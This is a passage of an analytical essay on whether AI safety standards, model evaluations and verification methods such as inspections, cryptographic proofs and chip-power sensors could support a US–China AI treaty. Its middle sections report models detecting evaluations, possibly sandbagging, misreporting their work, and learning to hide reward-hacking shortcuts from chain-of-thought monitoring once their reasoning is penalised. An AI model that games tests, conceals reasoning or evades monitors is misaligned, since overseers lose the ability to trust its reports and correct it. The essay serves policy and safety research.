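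Under Commitment 4, each developer that signs the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, judges whether the model meets them and decides whether to proceed. The code does constrain the criteria, in that developers should normally define tiers of risk by what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Once a developer has written down a measurable tier, an outsider can in principle hold the developer to it, but the developer still chooses where the tier lies.

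A few of the code's duties are already precise enough for an inspector to check. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning about it. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days. An inspector would need to establish when the developer learned of the incident, and could then compare that date with the date of the report.

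Other duties are so loosely worded that the European Commission has published a legal analysis of what they mean. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who manages risk inside the company. The commitment lists four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and calls for a "healthy risk culture". The analysis, published fifteen months after the code, interprets these terms by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and ends with a checklist. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already written a template for frameworks under the code. It also had to add its own interpretation where the code requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes. The AI Office and the courts will eventually settle what the code means, but two rival governments would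 have no equivalent body to settle such questions.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Developers were using capability tiers before the code existed. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted by then. Each company names capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without further protection, and promises to add that protection or stop if a model reaches one of them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to write such policies.

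Pistillo collected complaints about these thresholds, mainly that they were vague. OpenAI's policy at the time depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase reasonable observers could interpret differently. A good test of such wording, suggested earlier by the British government, is whether several observers with the same information would agree that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 revision did somewhat better because it specified the user (a novice with basic technical training) and the comparison (tools available in 2021), but it still depended on whether the help was "meaningful".

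Some US states have since given these private promises legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies in full to developers that train models with over 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

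The California law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to hold a model back. The developer has to set that threshold in its own framework, and the attorney general can then enforce it. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that promises something specific is easier to penalise than one that promises to take "appropriate" measures. Public criticism may push them to be more specific, but a treaty that relied on published frameworks would give both governments and companies the same reason to prefer vague promises.

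### China's pass marks

Chinese standards set the most precise numbers, though mostly for other dangers. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published basic safety requirements for generative AI services, and China turned them into a national standard in 2025. The 2024 text requires providers to assess their service before registering it with the regulator. They must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

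An inspector could already rerun that test. But its 31 risk categories range from subversion and discrimination to breaches of copyright and privacy, and a model that passed in every category might still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Chinese practice on extreme dangers looks more like practice elsewhere. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a voluntary framework for frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that models shouldn't cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Pistillo reports that 17 Chinese developers had promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which again lets each company set its own baseline.

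The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers with foreign contributors, found a similar gap internationally. Most of the 24 countries it assessed had done better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying compliance. It recommends that countries coordinate verification so that they can check and compare safety commitments. But it defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold, and leaves out military uses. If a treaty used this definition, it would be hard to determine which models the treaty covered.

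### Instructions for testers

Rules about thresholds are of little use without an agreed way to run the tests. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has drafted preliminary practices for automated benchmark tests in AI 800-2, which is voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, AI users and outside testing organisations. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft says benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers and less well when people take part. NIST has also begun writing texts on testing that standards bodies can develop further.

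The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes, built on the NIST draft in its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). The document is for outside testers who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. It asks them to first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then choose tests, checking whether each one measures that ability, whether it is still hard enough to tell the best models apart, and whether a model may have seen the questions during training.

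Its most specific advice concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. But if testers keep adjusting the prompt on the questions used for the final score, the model will look better than it is. It therefore advises testers to divide the questions into three sets, with two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% left untouched until the final run. NAAIMES calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more.

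Scoring only the held-back questions makes the result less precise. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on a 500-question test, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 percentage points when all 500 are scored, but nearly ±8 points when the tester holds back 100 and scores only those. An inspectorate that wanted both honest elicitation and a narrow interval would need much larger tests.

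Testers should also record everything that could change the score, including the model version, the company running it, how long it was allowed to reason, and whether its safeguards were on. They should ask each question several times, since answers vary even when the randomness setting is zero. If another AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human grades. They should keep full logs and read some of them to check whether the model found the answers online, misread the instructions, or showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

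With this guidance, the inspector in the earlier example could have asked whether anybody had tested the model with its safeguards off, how many prompts they tried, and where the logs were. If the developer couldn't answer, she or he would have had good reason to doubt the result. Still, nobody could breach the document as a standard, because its instructions to testers use "should", and standards bodies reserve "shall" for requirements.

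It also leaves out much of what a treaty would need. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it can help a tester establish that a model scores 60% on a virology test, but not whether that score means the model is dangerous. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Several of these are more directly relevant to catastrophic risk than the question-and-answer tests it covers.

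The NAAIMES document leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, which steps a tester with little money should put first, and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output doesn't mention the test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February post by the UK's AI Security Institute, had listed other questions the members hadn't settled: whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, how to test complete products as well as models, and how much testers should publish.

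Some members have since proposed answers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold weapons-related questions and successful techniques for bypassing safeguards. That is sensible for public reports, but in a treaty the other side would most want to see the withheld material. AISI says the network will focus on agents next.

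### Three requirements side by side

The previous section listed ten parts of a checkable requirement. To show more exactly where the instruments fall short, the table checks for each part in the duty to set risk criteria in CEN-CENELEC's draft, Commitment 4 of the EU code, and the test of answers in China's 2024 text.

| Part | CEN-CENELEC draft on risk management | EU code, Commitment 4 | China's test of answers |
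| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Keep systemic risks acceptable | Keep illegal and harmful content out of answers |
| Scope | Providers of AI systems, whatever their size or location | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Generative AI services for the public in China |
| Trigger | None; the duty runs through the system's whole life | A decision to develop, release or use the model | Registration with the regulator |
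| Obligation | Set objective criteria and judge the remaining risk by them | Set criteria, judge the model by them, decide whether to proceed | Put at least 1,000 questions and grade the answers |
| Quantity measured | Probability and severity of harm | Usually capabilities, which the developer defines | Share of acceptable answers |
| Method of measurement | Provider chooses | Developer chooses, within general rules on quality | Random draw from the provider's own question bank |
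| Threshold | Provider chooses | Developer chooses | 90% |
| Margin of error | Provider chooses | A safety margin of no fixed size | None |
| Evidence | Risk management file | Framework and report to the AI Office | Assessment report |
| Decision rule | Provider's judgement | Developer's judgement | Pass at 90% or above |

All three texts have a goal, a scope and some evidence to inspect. The two European texts let the developer being inspected choose the threshold, the method and the decision rule. An inspector could therefore find that a developer had no criteria or had ignored its own, but not that its criteria were too lax.

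The Chinese requirement has a threshold and a decision rule but no margin of error. It uses simple acceptance, so a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% will still pass about one time in six by luck. Having 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% would require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. A more serious weakness is that the provider writes the question bank. Even honest providers could therefore measure quite different things, and a dishonest one could fill the bank with easy questions.

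### The case for process standards, and the reply

Drafters have good reason to leave out numerical thresholds, because nobody yet knows which score on which test separates a safe model from a dangerous one. A committee that guessed would probably have to replace its figure before the standard was published. Companies can follow a process standard immediately. It requires them to look for dangers, put someone in charge of them and keep records, which may later provide evidence for where to set a threshold. When better tests arrive, companies can adopt them without waiting for a new standard.

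Medical device regulators have relied for years on a similar international risk standard, ISO 14971, which requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without saying what the criteria should be. But separate standards for particular kinds of equipment set many of the limits. The IEC's standard for electrical devices, for example, allows equipment connected directly to the heart to leak no more than 10 microamperes of current into the patient in normal use. CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves room for other standards to require specific methods for particular AI systems, but hardly any such standards exist for frontier models.

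Medical devices also show how a certified process can produce a dangerous product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants that was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to examine the products or make unannounced visits.

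An AI developer could honestly follow and document every step of its process, run the best tests it knew, and still release a model with a dangerous capability it had missed. A national regulator that learned of the danger could order the model off the market. But if a treaty required only that developers follow the process, inspectors would have to report that the state had complied.

For an agreement between rivals, process standards can supply the records and the named officials, but the limits must come from elsewhere. The negotiators could keep the EU code's requirement for measurable tiers and set the tiers themselves, instead of leaving them to the developers. Both governments would then need a test whose scores they trusted.

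## Whether tests of AI models are reliable enough to set a pass mark

Inspectors under the INF Treaty faced an easier question than any AI inspector is likely to face. They had to distinguish the Soviet Union's banned SS-20 missile from its permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside but carried a different warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they did this with a neutron detector. Trained experts from either side could repeat the measurement to check the result.

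Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that no instrument can show in advance what harm an AI model might do. This is the main objection to the second premise, that safety standards can define compliance precisely for AI. If nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, meeting a pass mark doesn't show that the model is safe.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because the neutron detector didn't measure danger either; it only showed which of two known missiles was in front of the inspector. But it gave the same result every time, that result settled the question in the treaty, and a missile's neutron output didn't change over the years. A test of an AI model may lack reliability (the same model gets different scores), validity (the score has little to do with the danger) or shelf life (the same threshold means something different in 2028 than it did in 2026).

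### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the goal as well as the moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but only with a special setup. With the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

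The two setups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version of the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

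Scores with the standard harness also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at a low one, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

Suppose a treaty required any model that scored above 80% on a hacking test to stay off the internet. If the test were as sensitive to the setup as ARC-AGI-3, a developer could keep its model online by using the standard setup to get a lower score. Developers have the opposite incentive on tests whose results they like to advertise. When the official ARC-AGI-3 setup gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 7.8%, OpenAI published a better result from its own setup, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparison needs a common setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

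A standard with a pass mark therefore has to specify the harness, the tools, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts. The NAAIMES document calls for testers to record such things, but a treaty would have to prescribe them. The harder task is choosing which setup to prescribe. A common harness is good for comparing models, which is why ARC Prize uses one. An inspector worried about misuse needs to know what a model can do with the best available software, because a determined user would have it. The adapted harness brought out the most ability, but it preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so the testers had less to examine.

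The best rule is probably to run both harnesses and use the higher score. The two best runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and $19,000, which a treaty body could easily afford. The body would also need questions that the models hadn't seen in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reduces the risk of prior exposure by reporting top scores only on question sets that it keeps from the public. These steps require careful drafting and some money, but reliability is the easiest of the three problems to fix.

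### Whether the score tracks the danger

A test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. ARC Prize tests models on puzzle games, but skill at such games is not why people worry about AI models, and ARC Prize acknowledges that its games lack the complexity of the real world.

Some developers try to tie tests to harm by running trials with people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the central steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's contribution. This is probably AI's closest equivalent to the neutron detector, but it requires many participants. If 10% of novices succeed unaided and 20% succeed with the model, researchers need about 200 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual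 5% significance level. By the time they finish, the developer may have released another model. And since the novices only simulate the attack, someone must still judge how much of their success would carry over to a real attack.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, has no scale with equal steps, so a five-point gain may be a small improvement or a huge one. This would be a serious problem for a treaty that limited progress to a certain number of points a year. It matters less for a pass mark, which only has to separate models above a line from those below it.

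AI models may also detect that they are being tested, a problem missile inspectors never had with missiles. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. An automated audit scored each model for misbehaviour, with lower scores being better. Fable 5.2, the most capable, did best with 2.67, and Haiku 5.5, the least capable, did worst with 3.19. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, according to an account of the paper by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It may have behaved better partly because it detected the audit, and Kaplan treats the comparison as preliminary.

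Developers also worry that a model might hide what it can do. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

A high score on a test of a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that scores high almost certainly has the ability, unless it had seen the answers. A model that scores low may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it badly, or it may have held back. A standard can therefore, with some confidence, require precautions such as tighter security when a model scores high. A pass mark for safety is much riskier because it grants permission on the basis of a low score.

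### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers can catch a model that is holding back by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A model that has recognised a test, or is about to cheat on one, often leaves signs of this in the text. Google has shown that training can easily remove those signs.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the safety report. The run was small and didn't feed into any released model. Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share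 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

An inspector who counted mentions of cheating would have reported a large improvement. But if the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

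A treaty could lead developers to cause the same thing deliberately. If it allowed signs of deception in no more than one in a thousand samples of a model's reasoning, each developer would have a reason to train its model until the samples met that limit, and the easiest way might be to teach the model to leave things out of its reasoning. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why.

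Any standard that relies on reading a model's reasoning should prohibit training against that reasoning and require the developer to keep training records that show it complied. Records are needed because a developer can penalize the reasoning by mistake, as Google did.

Even this might not keep the reasoning informative. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misreported their work without their reasoning showing any sign of a plan to deceive. Typically, the model wrote only that it would now summarise what it had done. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, but nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat less readable.

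Inspectors should still read the transcripts, because one in which a model plans to fool its testers would be strong evidence of a problem. However, even a thousand transcripts with no such plan would be only weak evidence that the model has no problem.

### How fast a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold avoids these difficulties because nobody has to question the model. Its problem is shelf life. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, which means that developers need about a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability. If a model takes 10^26 operations today, the computation needed to match it after t years is:

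C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

That gives 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 13 weeks, on the European Commission's assumptions about the chip. Two years later, about 700 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. A site with 25,000 chips is hard to hide, but 700 would fit in a small part of an ordinary commercial data centre.

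The result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Matching the model after two years takes 1.1 × 10^25 operations if efficiency triples each year, but 10^24 if it grows tenfold each year.

Supporters of compute thresholds could reply that developers would use their savings to train bigger models, so the most capable models would stay above the threshold even as older capabilities fell below it. This was a reasonable expectation for years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, until GPT-5, which would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the trend, broke the pattern. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

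On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that outsiders had assumed a much higher figure. Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations, although he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

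The news alarmed some people who had counted on compute monitoring to support a treaty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most proposed agreements, because computing clusters too small to monitor might soon become dangerous. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since could cut this to about 10^26. If so, the strongest models are still only just above the threshold.

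Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Cutting the threshold by a factor of ten offsets about 15 months of gains, if gains are sixfold a year.

### Revising the number, or replacing it

One answer is to revise the threshold on a schedule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper. It expects states to adjust which hardware they monitor as algorithms improve. The treaty could lower the threshold by a factor of six every year unless both governments agreed otherwise. Neither government could then keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing to negotiate.

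But the schedule would be only as accurate as the estimate of efficiency gains it is based on. If efficiency actually tripled each year, the threshold would be four times too strict after two years. If it grew tenfold each year, the threshold would be nearly three times too lax. A falling threshold would also cover more people over time. After three years, it would apply to anyone who could use about 115 H100s for three months, which could include universities.

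In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has some advantages over other measures. It summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

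Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's models show this. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
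| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss is also easy to manipulate. For example, a developer can make it look worse by changing how training ends, without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. For a treaty, the two governments would first have to agree on a common text for measuring loss, because each company uses its own data and units.

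Tests of the finished model are harder to game, because a developer that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the public version of the index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own version, according to figures quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. If the two versions have similar units, the range for Gemini 3 Pro equals about six months of progress at that rate.

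A score for the finished model also comes late, because the developer may already be using the model by then. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, and the company was already using the strongest of them internally. A standard that covered only released products would not have applied to that one.

### Several indicators together

Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

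Drafters would have to decide what happens when the indicators disagree. Suppose there are four indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and any one of them can trigger a warning. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. That is tolerable if a warning only obliges the developer to run more tests, but far too high if it leads to an accusation against a government. Requiring all four to agree would make false alarms very rare, but a developer could then avoid a warning by keeping a single indicator low.

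People who see all the evidence may still disagree about what it means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, although METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Two rival governments would probably have more trouble than this willing company and friendly assessor did.

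### Standards that don't measure danger

Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting standards that don't depend on how dangerous a model is. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours and type of all their computing work, and who ran it. Auditors would then check how much of that work went into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

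Somebody still has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, and a company could try to disguise one kind of work as another. But the quantity is measured in chip-hours, which inspectors can compare with the number of chips on the site. Similarly, a security standard can specify who may copy a model's weights (its trained parameters), or how long a developer must keep its training logs, without determining how dangerous the model is. Such rules would need updating as attackers improved, but a better training algorithm wouldn't immediately make them obsolete.

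Such rules would make a dangerous model harder to steal and would preserve the evidence inspectors would need if the danger were discovered later. But like process standards, they wouldn't stop a developer from releasing the model.

The second premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Safety standards can define compliance precisely for computation, records, security and the way testers run a test, and they can impose duties when a model scores highly on a test of a dangerous ability. They can't yet set a score that shows a model is safe, so if a treaty permitted powerful models because they reached a pass mark, its inspectors couldn't establish that those models were safe. MIRI thinks the science of testing might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development. A treaty could start with limits on computation and rules for security and records, then add pass marks if the tests became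 reliable enough.

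## How outsiders could check that a standard is being followed

Rules on computation, security and record-keeping can be precise enough for an inspector to apply, but the inspector has to look inside buildings that companies and governments guard closely. The third premise is that outsiders can inspect these buildings without learning secrets they should not have.

Suppose a treaty requires developers to pass a hacking test before they release a large model, and a developer declares that its new model has passed. An inspector who wants to rerun the test needs access to the model, whose weights a rival state would want to copy. The developer must not see the questions in advance, because it could train the model on them. The chips that run the test may also be in the same hall as machines used by an intelligence agency. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security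 tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state has to be open to show that it is complying, but it may believe that openness makes it less secure. They consider the tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

Some technical standards set rules for models, tests and security, and inspectors verify that developers follow them. Others give inspectors the means to verify compliance. They might specify identification numbers for chips, a common format for logs, digital signatures on records, enclosures that show whether anyone has opened them, or rooms where visitors can test a model but not copy it. A developer could meet all the standards of this second kind and still release a dangerous model, but without them an inspector mostly has to take the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that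 the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures for computing power that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### One claim, several things to check

To confirm that a model passed the agreed test before deployment, an inspector has to establish that the developer ran the test as the standard prescribes, that customers are using the model that was tested, and that the test came before deployment. If the treaty covers every large model, the inspector must also establish that no other large model went untested.

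*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work in a similar way. For declared computing work, inspectors check that the models and outputs were produced as the developer says, and that the models have the required properties. They then check whether known data centres are doing undeclared work, and whether there are data centres they don't know about. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes smaller users.

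*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November, describes three ways of checking such claims and treats them as complementary. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with a right of access, proof-based verification on mathematics, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment in and around data centres. The paper cautions that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others.

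### People with a right of access

With oversight, the developer files a declaration listing the model, the test, the test date and the score, and keeps the evidence on its own premises. An inspector visits and, in a secure room, puts new questions to the model, which runs on the developer's machines so that the weights never leave the building. The inspector reads the answers and a sample of the original logs, compares the test date with the release date, and interviews the staff who ran the test.

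California applies this approach domestically. Its frontier AI law also gives government bodies powers to verify what companies disclose, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Other industries have stronger precedents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

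An inspector who tests a model in a secure room can't tell by looking whether it is the one that customers use. One remedy is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The inspector can write down the fingerprint during the test. But to compare it with the model in service, someone has to compute the fingerprint again on the developer's own machines, which the inspector then has to trust.

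Several staff would probably know about a swap and could expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, but of unclear effectiveness. Their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A small team in a country that punishes leaks severely might keep a violation secret for a long time.

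Secure rooms can stop a visitor from copying the weights, but a skilled inspector who questions a rival's best model for a day will still learn a lot about what it can do. A standard for such rooms would have to specify which devices visitors may bring, which of the model's answers they may take away, and who examines the machines beforehand.

### Proofs that reveal no weights

Cryptography can let outsiders check that the released model is the one that was tested. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then supplies a mathematical proof with each answer, showing that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. It uses zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation is correct and that can keep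 its inputs hidden. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow frontier development.

For the hacking test, the developer might file its commitment with the inspectorate on 1 March, which puts the date on record. The inspectorate sends its questions on 10 March, receives the answers with their proofs, and grades them. After the release in April, inspectors send the public service ordinary queries and ask for proofs against the same commitment. If the developer has substituted another model, it can't supply those proofs. The inspectorate holds the commitment, answers and proofs, but not the weights.

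The questions are less well protected. The developer sees them when it runs the test, so the inspectorate can use each set only once. The proofs also cover only the answers that come with them, and they would not reveal a model that the developer never committed to. They also would not show that the testers gave the model the right tools or enough time to reason. If the test itself is poor, the inspectorate will learn little from the score, even with mathematical proof that the model produced it.

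The idea has support in China too. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened, without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

Proofs about training are harder. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains how this affects the choice of treaty. If governments paused training altogether, inspectors would only have to establish that the monitored chips were running existing, permitted models (inference). If governments allowed training up to some number of operations, inspectors would have to verify the training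 itself, which is technically more demanding. A rule that requires a test for every run above 10^26 operations also involves verifying training, because inspectors need to know how large each run was.

### Equipment in and around the data centre

A developer could keep training a model after it passes the test, so customers would get an untested version. Equipment that monitors the chips could reveal this. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the power supply of a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained models, ran them (inference) or sat idle. Software learned the current patterns of permitted activity, which was inference and idling, and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.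 When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

In this case, the developer declares that the chips have done only inference since the test. Inspectors compare the declaration with the recordings they hold of the current, and need no access to the weights or customers' data. The sensor can show that no further training took place on the chips it monitors, but not that the model passed its test.

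The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, as a large training run should cause. Kimpson also found that the monitor's reliability depends on the reference recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But an operator who corrupted the recording could cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

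Sensors of this kind are one of six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught.

| Layer | Evidence it would give outsiders | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip has done | Suppliers that one side distrusts; insecure chips may need replacing |
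| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals, to check that declared work accounts for the total | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis |
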